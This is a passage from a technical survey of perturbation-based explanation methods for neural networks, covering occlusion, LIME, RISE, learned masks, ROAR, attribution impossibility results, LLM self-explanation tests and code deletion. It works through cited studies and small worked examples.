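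The choice of superpixels has a large effect on LIME's explanations. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four ways of dividing up the image and found that the parts LIME marks as relevant vary strongly between them. Quick-Shift, LIME's default, agreed least with the areas that a person had marked. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove that LIME's explanation approaches a fixed limit as the number of samples grows, but this limit is for a given set of superpixels, so more samples can't remove the variation between sets. The limit is similar to the sum of integrated gradients over each superpixel, which connects LIME, a method that uses only outputs, with one that uses gradients.

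RISE doesn't use superpixels, but it needs more runs. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per photograph for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and some maps were still noisy. To compare methods, they removed pixels from highest score to lowest and measured the area under the curve of the class probability as the pixels were removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall fast, so a smaller area is better. On ResNet-50, the area was 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for a sliding square. RISE also scored best when they started from a blurred image and restored the pixels in the same order.

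The differences are modest, and the methods ran the model very different numbers of times. LIME used 1,000 samples, the sliding square about 441 positions, and RISE 8,000 masks. The results don't show which method is best for the same number of runs.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) groups all these methods into one family of 26, which differ in how they remove a feature, which output they measure and how they summarise the results. Mixing these choices gave more than 60 new methods. The paper traces the shared idea back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one respect. Some methods in the family search for one small set of pixels that has a large effect when hidden or kept, instead of scoring every region.

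### Explanations that make predictions

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, began the search for such sets by defining an explanation as a rule that predicts how the network responds to certain inputs. Two examples are "the output is 'robin' exactly when the image shows a robin" and "rotating the image doesn't change the output." One can then measure how faithful a rule is by counting how often its prediction is wrong.

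An accurate rule can still be useless. For example, the rule "rotating the image by up to θ degrees doesn't change the output" is always true if θ is 0. A rule for 30 degrees includes the rules for all smaller angles, so the most informative rule is the one with the largest θ for which it holds.

For a single photograph, the rule might be that blurring a certain region stops the network from recognising the object, which anyone can test by blurring it. Guided backpropagation produces a picture but no comparable prediction to test. Fong and Vedaldi also object to the gradient map because, for a linear classifier, it is the same for every image and so can't explain any particular one.

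They describe the deleted region with a mask m, which gives each pixel u a value from 0 to 1. With 1 for a pixel that stays and 0 for one that goes, the three replacements are:

- **Constant:** m(u)x(u) + (1 − m(u))μ, where μ is an average colour.
- **Noise:** m(u)x(u) + (1 − m(u))η(u), where η(u) is a random value.
- **Blur:** a Gaussian blur at u with width σ₀(1 − m(u)), where σ₀ is 10.

The 2017 paper gives the width of the blur as σ₀m(u). This would blur a pixel most when its mask value is 1, which contradicts the other two formulas. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) replaces m(u) with 1 − m(u), which also fits the objectives of the 2017 paper.

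There are two such objectives. In the deletion game, one looks for the smallest deletion that destroys the score of class c:

minimise λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(x; m)

Here f_c(x; m) is the output for the altered image, ‖1 − m‖₁ is the total amount deleted, and λ is the price of deletion. In the preservation game, one looks for the smallest part of the image that is enough to keep the score high:

minimise λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(x; m)

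The deletion and preservation games can give different answers. If a photograph shows two robins and either one would be enough for the label, the deletion game has to hide both birds, while the preservation game can keep just one.

The search runs 300 steps of gradient descent on the mask for each photograph, which Fong and Vedaldi contrast with 5,000 samples for LIME. They call their method model-agnostic, but as Petsiuk and colleagues point out, it needs access to the network's gradients. It therefore works on any network whose gradients can be computed, but not on a model that returns only its outputs, where the grey square, LIME and RISE can still be used.

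### Masks that exploit the network

Unlike an occlusion square, a learned mask can take any shape that lowers the score, so the search is good at finding odd patterns that trigger weaknesses in the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added highly structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it should have deleted a pole but instead put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Both masks met the objective of stopping the network from recognising the image, but they showed the network's weaknesses rather than its reasons for labelling an ordinary photograph.

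Noise and constant colours make such patterns easier to create than blur does, because they allow sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi therefore prefer blur, and they make three further changes:

- They shift the image by a few random pixels at each step, so a mask that works only in one exact position gains little.
- They learn the mask at a low resolution, 28 × 28 for the network GoogLeNet, and enlarge it smoothly by a factor of eight.
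- They add a total-variation penalty, like the one in representation inversion, but on the mask instead of the image.

The full objective is then

minimise λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E[f_c(shifted x; m)]

where ∇m(u) is the change in the mask around pixel u, β is 3 and E is the average over the random shifts.

To test the remedies, they simplified the learned masks by blurring and thresholding them, then applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They had learned the masks using only blur, but the class probability fell quickly whether they replaced the masked region with blur, noise or a constant. A mask that depended on a peculiarity of blurred images would probably have failed with noise or a constant, so this is good evidence that the masks cover regions the network needs, at least for GoogLeNet.

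The search starts with the smallest circle at the centre of the image that suppresses almost the entire score, and this starting point may also affect the result. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre, so starting there probably helps more with these photographs than it would with a cluttered street scene.

### What the learned masks found

For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then covered each by hand, and hiding the spoon lowered the probability of that label more than hiding the jar. They suspected that the training photographs for "chocolate sauce" contained more spoons than jars, and this appeared to be true of the ones they looked at. The network depended on the spoon in this photograph, but the cause remains a guess because they didn't retrain the network without the spoons.

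Covering a highlighted region can also refute an explanation. Contrastive excitation backprop, a competing method, highlighted the back bumper of a truck. Covering the bumper raised the probability of the truck's class from 0.717 to 0.850, while covering a box based on the learned mask lowered it considerably. So the bumper did not support the label in the way the heat map suggested. Because the test used probabilities rather than scores, the bumper may have been evidence for some other class.

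Fong and Vedaldi compared methods across many images by drawing the tightest box around the area each method's map highlighted and blurring its contents. On average, their own masks needed the smallest boxes to suppress 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the class probability. This is unsurprising, because their search for a mask optimises nearly the same thing, using the same network and kind of blur.

The masks also made it possible to test whether animals' eyes were more important than their feet. They were, on average, in 3,558 photographs from 76 classes. For tigers, the average mask value was 3.82 times as high at the feet as at the eyes, so the mask removed much more of the eyes. For bison, the ratio was only 1.07.

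Fong and Vedaldi also used the mask search on adversarial images, where it produced visibly abnormal masks. A classifier trained on these masks told adversarial from clean images with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the masks to the adversarial images restored the network's original label in 40.64% of 5,000 cases.

The results were less impressive in the pointing game, where a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on an object of the right class. On about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the hit rates were:

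| Method | Hits |
|---|---|
| Always pointing at the centre | 27.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 32.7% |
| Gradient map | 36.4% |
| Learned mask | 37.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 41.1% |
| Occlusion | 44.5% |
| Occlusion with soft, blurred circles | 45.4% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 51.0% |

Plain occlusion thus beat Fong and Vedaldi's more elaborate method by seven percentage points. They had not expected their method to do well, because the deletion game is designed to find the smallest important part or a spurious cue. If the network relies on a spoon to recognise a sauce, pointing at the spoon is the right explanation, but it doesn't count as a hit on the sauce. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same objection to measuring explanations by location, citing a network that recognises cars by the road.

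That can't be the whole reason, however. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their search failed to produce useful maps for very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties on the mask. On ImageNet, where one object usually dominates, using the learned masks to draw a box around the object gave errors of 43–44%, compared with 49–51% for occlusion.

### Fixing the size of the mask

The deletion game has a less visible weakness in λ, which sets how much deletion is worth a given drop in the score. There is no natural exchange rate between the two. In the five-pixel network, let the replacement value be 0 and the output be the first pooled unit, whose activation is 2. The best mask then depends on λ as follows:

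| λ | Best mask | Activation left |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | deletes the first and second pixels | 0 |
| between 0.4 and 2 | reduces the second pixel to a quarter of its value | 0.5 |
| above 2 | deletes nothing | 2 |

Whether the first pixel is part of the explanation depends on a number that a person chose. In a real search, a person also chooses a second number, which controls smoothness.

Fong and colleagues removed this trade-off in 2019 by fixing the area of the mask in advance. Among sufficiently smooth masks that keep a fraction a of the image, they look for the one with the highest output:

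mₐ = arg max f(x; m), subject to ‖m‖₁ = a · (number of pixels)

They repeat this for several areas and select the smallest area whose mask reaches a chosen output, usually the output for the whole photograph. They call this mask an extremal perturbation. Its meaning is clear because no smaller mask should be able to produce the same output.

To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and penalise their distance from a list with the right numbers of zeros and ones. This penalty reintroduces a weight, but they can make it as large as the computation allows, because the area has to be almost exact anyway. The way they build the mask makes it smooth, so smoothness needs no penalty. They also maximise the class score before softmax instead of the probability.

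Gradient descent can miss a better mask, and the search covers only smooth masks with the areas tried, so "no smaller mask" means only that this search found none. With six areas between 5% and 80%, the true minimum area could be well below the reported one.

Better control also costs more, at 1,600 steps per area:

| Method | Needs gradients | Runs per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square (64 pixels, steps of 8) | no | about 441 |
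| LIME (default) | no | 1,000 |
| RISE | no | 4,000–8,000 |
| Learned mask (2017) | yes | 300 |
| Extremal perturbation (six areas) | yes | 9,600 |

Each run of the last two methods includes a backward pass.

The new masks did better in the pointing game than the 2017 method, which Fong and colleagues describe as not competitive. On COCO with VGG-16, the new masks scored 51.5%, compared with 50.8% for RISE and 54.2% for Grad-CAM. The masks are nearly all zeros and ones, so Fong and colleagues added up masks of four different areas and smoothed the sum to get a single point. This probably helped with small objects.

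Varying the area also shows the order in which parts of an object matter. At 5% of the image, the masks kept a banjo's fretboard and an elephant's tusk, and larger masks added more of the object. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it, so the rest must have been lowering the score.

Fong and colleagues report that in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the mask grew towards the smallest sufficient area. They conclude that the network mostly accumulates evidence steadily. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an image passes automatically if its smallest sufficient area is 5% or 10%, which leaves at most one smaller area to test.

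Fong and colleagues applied the same search inside the network, hiding whole feature maps in a middle layer of GoogLeNet to find the smallest set that kept the class score. In one example, 25 of the layer's 528 feature maps were enough. They then applied a form of representation inversion to the layer twice, once with all its feature maps and once with only those in the set. Comparing the two resulting images shows which of the patterns retained by the layer belong to the feature maps in the set.

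## What a change in output can and cannot show

Covering part of a photograph and running the network again shows exactly what the network outputs for the altered photograph. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the network recognised a dog by its face. The result can mislead them if the altered photograph is too strange, if other parts of the input make up for the missing one, or if they use it to predict the effect of changes nobody has tried. Checking an explanation by deleting more of the input has a separate problem.

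### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with patches blacked out is an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike the network's training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how such inputs affect predictions, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs divided into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. As they blacked out more patches, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the patches were black, most predictions had little to do with the original label. The predicted label changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

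A vision transformer takes each image patch as a separate token, so researchers can leave patches out instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues left patches out of the input to a small vision transformer, it usually predicted the same label even with large parts of the image missing. When the label changed, it tended to change to a related one.

The black patches also spoiled the explanations. On the ResNet, LIME's top-ranked patches depended heavily on the colour used for hidden patches, and two colours agreed hardly more than two random rankings would. Jain and colleagues then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. They compared four rankings for each network:

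- LIME on the same network
- LIME on a copy trained from a different random start
- LIME on the other type of network
- a random ranking

On the ResNet, all four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own LIME ranking changed them most often, while the random ranking and the ResNet's ranking had little effect.

The two networks differ in architecture as well as in how patches are removed from their inputs, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the black patches caused the problem. A further experiment does show this, because when a ResNet was trained on images with half the patches blacked out, its own LIME ranking also beat the other three. The problem probably affects LIME and RISE more than a single sliding square, because those two methods hide about half of the image in a typical sample.

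### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had already built a test around retraining, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method under test.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. Make separate datasets with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
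3. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on each altered training set and measure its accuracy on the matching test set. Do this five times and average the results.
4. Compare the accuracy with that for a random ranking and for an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than these do.

Retraining can help show whether a network's accuracy drops because information was removed or because the altered images are unfamiliar. A ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 0.5% accurate when 90% of the pixels were deleted at random. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

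The explanation methods did badly. On ImageNet, with 90% of the pixels replaced, the retrained networks had these accuracies:

| Ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient map | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

The last two methods compute gradient maps for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared maps, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level of deletion. Their figures contain a small exception. On photographs of birds with 10% of the pixels replaced, guided backpropagation lowered accuracy to 58.5%, while the random ranking lowered it to 60.1%.

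It is odd for a method to do worse than chance, and the design of the test may be partly responsible. The ranking depends on the photograph, so the replaced pixels can trace the outline of a bird, and the new network can learn to recognise that outline. Its accuracy would then stay high, which counts against the method. The effect would be especially strong for guided backpropagation, because its pictures resemble the photograph.

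The test also rewards smooth maps. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps more easily than one large hole. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that merely smoothing an attribution map improved its ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls this a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, which may account for some of their large lead.

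A deeper difficulty is that ROAR explains the data more than the original network. Hooker and colleagues illustrate their test with 16 features, of which only four contain the signal z:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, y = 1 if z > 0

Here η is a fluctuation that all 16 features share, ε is a little separate noise in each, and a is zero for 12 of them. They deleted those 12 first, as the worst possible ranking would. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR.

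But the original model may well need those 12 features. They contain the fluctuation η, which the model can subtract from the informative features, just as the second pixel in Kindermans and colleagues' example cancelled the flicker. Deleting them breaks the subtraction, but a retrained model can use the four remaining features instead, because η affects each of them differently. In that case, the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly shows that the original model relied on the deleted features, and ROAR doesn't show this. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one, but reply that if accuracy does drop after retraining, the deleted inputs were very probably informative to the original network too.

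### Why strangeness matters for a single network

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of the argument for ROAR. They say that when a single trained network's output drops after some features are replaced, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different network.

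Another objection to strange inputs is that people expect an explanation to reflect what a network has learned from data, but its output for an unfamiliar input also depends on accidents such as the random initial weights. For example, if a network trained to judge whether single words are positive outputs 0.95 for "great", one can explain that output by replacing the word with a blank token, which never occurred in the sentiment training, and measuring the drop in output. The score for "great" is 0.45 if the output for the blank is 0.5, but only 0.05 if it is 0.9, even though the network has learned the same thing about "great" in both cases.

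They propose including altered inputs in training. For every text in a batch, they add a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random, with the same label. On six datasets, this lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. Unlike ROAR, the method explains the same network that performs the task. Using it on a network that someone else has already trained requires training that network further.

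Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing tokens from the input to two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, without the extra training. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the removed token with a mask token or blocked attention to it. Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Deleting tokens or setting their embeddings to zero often lowered accuracy more.

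The most natural-looking method, which fills the gap with words from another language model and averages the predictions, did worst. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below the best. This doesn't prove that its texts were stranger, because a new word can also change the correct label. If the method replaces "great" with "terrible" in "a great film", the sentence is still ordinary, but its original label is now wrong. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a network confused by the input from one that correctly classifies a changed sentence.

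### When inputs replace or need each other

The effect of a deletion also depends on what remains. Take two models with two inputs, both equal to 1, and use 0 as the replacement value:

| Inputs left in place | max(x₁, x₂) | x₁ · x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a function has two inputs, both equal to 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. If the output is the maximum of the two, deleting either input changes nothing, so both get an occlusion score of 0 even though the output depends entirely on them. A photograph with two robins can behave this way if one bird is enough for the label. If the output is the product, deleting either input reduces it to 0, so both get a score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. This is how a network behaves when it needs both a beak and a wing.

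Shapley values average each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs can be added. The first input added raises the maximum by 1 and the second adds nothing, while the product rises by 1 only when the second is added. Each input therefore gets ½ in both models, so Shapley values don't distinguish a model in which either input is enough from one in which both are necessary. LIME with equal weights also gives each input ½ in both models.

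The full table does distinguish them, and one can condense the difference into a single number, the interaction:

f(both) − f(only x₁) − f(only x₂) + f(neither)

This is −1 for the maximum and +1 for the product. A negative value means that the inputs duplicate each other's effect, and a positive value means that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Testing every pair takes many measurements, since fifty superpixels have 1,225 pairs, and it still misses effects that require three regions at once.

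Deleting inputs one after another without restoring them can also expose redundancy. Let the model be max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1x₃, with all three inputs equal to 1. Occlusion ranks x₃ first because it is the only input whose deletion alone changes the output. Deleting the inputs in occlusion order takes the output from 1.1 to 1, then 1, then 0. The Shapley values are ½, ½ and 0.1, which rank x₃ last, and deleting in that order takes the output from 1.1 to 1.1, then 0.1, then 0. After two deletions, the output has fallen by 1 under the Shapley ranking but by only 0.1 under the occlusion ranking.

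Redundancy also limits ROAR, because a retrained network may keep its accuracy until every copy of some information is removed. Hooker and colleagues repeat the test at several levels of deletion to catch such sudden drops. The 63.53% accuracy with only a tenth of the pixels left suggests that photographs contain a great deal of redundancy.

### Testing deletion with deletion

Researchers usually score an explanation with a sequence of deletions like the one in the last example. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a general form of this method because people had been judging heatmaps by eye. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a version called pixel-flipping, which replaces pixels with zeros or random values. If the explanation ranks the pixels well, replacing them in that order makes the output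 fall quickly, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison of RISE with LIME.

This gives an advantage to explanations that themselves come from deletion. In the five-pixel network, occlusion ranks the second pixel first if the replacement value is 0 and the third pixel first if it is 2. Deleting the top-ranked pixel changes the unit's activation from 2 to the following:

| Replacement value in the test | Map made with 0 | Map made with 2 |
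|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each map does best in the test that uses its own replacement value, and in the other test, changing the inputs it highlights has no effect on the output. A good result therefore shows only that the map and the test use the same replacement value.

Hase and colleagues searched directly for the explanation with the best score. One of their scores, sufficiency, measures how much confidence a model loses when only the selected tokens remain. Random search draws sets of tokens at random, scores each one and keeps the best. With about 1,000 runs of the model for each method, it beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. Random search uses no theory of how the model works, and it won because it optimises the same score that the test measures.

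When the score instead measured how much confidence the model loses without the selected tokens, LIME beat random search in 7 of 10 comparisons. Optimising a score therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage when there are too many possible sets to search at random. A more systematic search, which repeatedly alters a set and keeps any improvement, had the best average in every sufficiency comparison.

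On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, random search found small sets of tokens that made an ordinary BERT model slightly more confident than the full text did. The average sufficiency, which is the drop in confidence when the model sees only the selected tokens, was −1.5 points, compared with 15.4 for a model trained on incomplete texts. Lower is better, but Hase and colleagues argue that the ordinary model only seems easier to explain, because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence close to 0 or 1.

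They nonetheless defend optimising the score once a model has trained on incomplete texts. If the question is which few tokens keep the prediction, searching for them directly is the right method. That is reasonable, but the score then defines the explanation, so it cannot also be independent evidence for it. Better evidence comes from a test that differs from the method, such as Fong and Vedaldi's check that masks learned with blur also worked with noise. Another option is to train a network on data where only known features can lead to the right answer, as with the snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment.

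### What attributions can't determine

Even carefully computed attribution scores are not a reliable way to answer some questions. A bank customer may want to know whether a higher credit score would make a loan more likely, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can be used to answer such questions about changing a feature near its present value.

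Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Occlusion isn't complete, as its scores for the maximum and the product show.

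A model with one feature x is enough to see the problem. Let x be 1 and the baseline be 0. Completeness then forces the score to be f(1) − f(0):

| Model | Score at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | output rises |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | none |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | output falls |
| \|2x − 1\| | 0 | output rises |

The first three models have the same score but respond differently. The last has a score of zero even though its output is sensitive to x. The score compares two distant points, but the question is about the slope at one of them.

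The theorem extends this to many features under two conditions:

- The feature can vary over an interval around its present value, and the baseline gives some weight to the part of that interval outside the range of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

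Suppose a person uses the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The theorem states that their worst-case probability of being correct among models whose output rises, plus their worst-case probability among models whose output falls, is at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. The proof shows that for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both, because one can adjust the model far from the present input until it gets that score.

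This is a statement about the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting which direction of change raises the output and whether the feature matters. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image features were single pixels, so the image result doesn't carry over directly to scores for whole regions.

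They also calculate how often the signs disagree for simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a has a standard normal distribution. According to their proposition, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. The rate depends on the baseline more than the printed conditions suggest. For n = 2 and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the score is positive if a > 2.5 and the slope is positive if a > 0.5, so the signs disagree about 30% of the time. If the baseline is the single value 0.8, which also meets the printed conditions, the signs disagree about 2% of the time.

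Some questions can still be answered despite the theorem. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its scores do reveal its behaviour. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient gives the right answer. For a larger change, one can make the change and run the model, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the question is precise enough. Covering a dog's face with a grey square is a test of this kind, so the theorem doesn't affect the finding that the square lowers the probability of "pomeranian". But it does cast doubt on using a summary score to infer the effects of other changes. In one medical study that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on patient survival. The last row of the table shows why that doesn't follow.

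*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and argues that scoring groups of features can avoid the problem. Group scores do help with redundancy. In both the maximum and the product, the pair gets a score of 1, so the inputs don't appear irrelevant. But because the score is the same in both models, it doesn't show whether one input alone would have been enough.

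### Large language models

A large language model can write its own explanation, for example that it judged a review positive because of the word "delightful". Researchers often test such a self-explanation by deleting the words it mentions and checking whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that these tests are unreliable, for several reasons:

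- The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.
- Removing a comma can change the answer, so a change needn't mean that the deleted words mattered.
- The parts of a text don't contribute independently.
- The model may answer from what it learned in training. Some models go on predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one is gone.
- An unnatural text may lead the model to refuse to answer.

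These objections concern the use of perturbation to test self-explanations, not perturbation in general, and most are reasons to improve the controls rather than give up the test. Researchers can run each prompt many times and compare how often each answer occurs, delete the same number of other words to see how much change to expect from any edit of that size, and count refusals separately.

The objection about knowledge from training partly supports the tests. If the answer stays the same without the sentiment words, it didn't depend on them alone, and an explanation that names them as the reason is doubtful. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that such a result can be read as evidence of an unfaithful explanation. The independence objection is harder to answer, because several words may each be enough to produce the answer, just as a maximum stays the same when one of two equally large inputs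 is removed. The unchanged answer then shows that the removed words weren't necessary, but not that the model ignored them.

Perturbing the model's attention instead of its input keeps the text natural. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) multiply the attention scores of one token by 0.1 throughout the model and measure how much less likely the original continuation becomes. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with the continuation "fries", suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect. They say that this method avoids the shift in the input distribution that other deletions cause, but the altered attention pattern may itself be unlike any that occurred in training. The multiplication also doesn't always suppress a token, because it raises negative attention scores.

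Deiseroth and colleagues also found that suppressing single tokens often fails when the input is redundant, particularly with images, where an object covers several patches. They therefore suppress tokens with similar embeddings together. For a photograph of a panda, this gave a clearer map than suppressing one patch at a time. The method works only when the redundant tokens resemble each other. Two different phrases can supply the same fact, and suppressing one would leave the other in place.

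In the opposite case, tokens matter only together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where a name in a claim supports the verdict because the same name occurs in the evidence. Separate scores for the two occurrences can't show this connection, so some methods score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer spans.

The number of runs required is a serious obstacle to testing tokens by deletion. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, deleting each token once takes 1,000 runs, and deleting each pair takes another 499,500. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the exponential computation time of Shapley values among the limitations of SHAP for language models, along with the lack of a clear rule for choosing what replaces a removed word.

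## Deleting statements from a program

Projection works on images because any numbers it produces can be shown as colours, and perturbation works because a grey square can hide part of a photograph while leaving the rest intact. Arbitrary numbers can't be shown as program code. Part of a program can be removed, but this is more likely to disturb the rest, so researchers have applied perturbation to code models more readily than projection.

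### Projections that match no token

In *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, Russell, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network to find security flaws in C and C++ functions. A preprocessing program reduces each function to tokens from a vocabulary of 156, and the network represents each token by 13 numbers. Each of the network's 512 filters spans nine tokens and all 13 numbers for each token. After ReLU, max pooling keeps each filter's largest value over the whole function.

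Applying Zeiler and Fergus's procedure to one of these pooled values would produce nine lists of 13 numbers, at the position recorded by the switch. But only 156 such lists represent tokens, and the projected lists would almost certainly not be among them.

Picking the nearest token can give the wrong answer. In an invented network that represents each token with two numbers, `<` is (0.4, 0.2), `<=` is (0.8, 0.6), and a filter has the weights (0.5, 0.5). The token `<=` gives an activation of 0.7, so the projection is 0.7 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.35, 0.35). This is much closer to `<` than to `<=`, although `<=` caused the activation. In C, confusing the two can make a loop write past the end of an array.

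With a single convolutional layer, the projection is just a scaled copy of the filter, as in the five-pixel network, so one may as well skip the projection and print the nine tokens at the position of the switch.

Russell and colleagues' best detector on real code passes the pooled values to a random forest, a collection of decision trees, instead of the network's own final layers. A random forest has neither a gradient nor weights to transpose, so a backward pass can't start from the detector's output. Deleting tokens and rerunning the detector would still work.

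### Deconvolution on text

Researchers have adapted backward methods to networks that process ordinary text. In *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) used the gradient to score the words and sentences of film reviews. They inverted the network's prediction, treated the result as the correct label, and computed how strongly each word affected the resulting error. Because they reduced each projected vector to a single score, they did not have to display the vector itself. The highest-scoring sentences formed a summary of the review.

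Vanni, Ducoffe and colleagues (2018) adapted the deconvnet for text in *Text Deconvolution Saliency (TDS)*. Their network represents each word by 128 numbers and has 512 filters, each three words wide. They run the filters in reverse to get 128 numbers per word, then add these up to get the word's score. In one negative film review, the word frequencies suggested a positive review, but the network correctly classified it as negative. The highlighted words included parts of "if i am being honest and" and "fell asleep".

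The sum is hard to interpret because the individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning. Rotating all the embeddings and filters in the same way leaves every activation unchanged, but it can change the sum. For example, a rotation of 45 degrees turns a projected vector of (1, −1), which sums to 0, into (1.4, 0), which sums to 1.4. The word's score therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes that doesn't affect the network's output.

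Vanni and colleagues also replace the layers that choose the class with the reversed filters, so a word gets the same score whichever class one wants to explain. They compared their scores only with a statistic based on word frequencies and didn't delete the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changed. This matters less because their stated purpose was to find linguistic patterns rather than to explain the network. Vanni, Corneli and colleagues (2020) later proposed a weighted version of the score in *From text saliency to linguistic objects*.

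The same calculation may need a different interpretation when it is applied to text or code instead of images. In images, pooling makes a network less sensitive to small shifts and distortions, but *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2018) suggests that pooling probably has a different role in text. There seems to be no published deconvnet for source code models.

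### Deleting code without a neutral replacement

The following Java bubble sort, invented for illustration, repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. The comments number its statements.

```java
static void sort(int[] a) {
    int n = a.length;                          // 1
    for (int i = 0; i < n - 1; i++) {          // 2
        for (int j = 0; j < n - 1 - i; j++) {  // 3
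            if (a[j] > a[j + 1]) {             // 4
                int t = a[j];                  // 5
                a[j] = a[j + 1];               // 6
                a[j + 1] = t;                  // 7
            }
        }
    }
}
```

Using Java's empty statement, a lone semicolon, as the equivalent of the grey square can break a program. Replacing statement 1 with a semicolon leaves `n` undeclared, and replacing statement 5 does the same to `t`, so in both cases the program no longer compiles. Without statement 6, the routine compiles but overwrites data, turning 3 1 into 3 3. Deleting statement 4 and everything inside it leaves two loops that do nothing.

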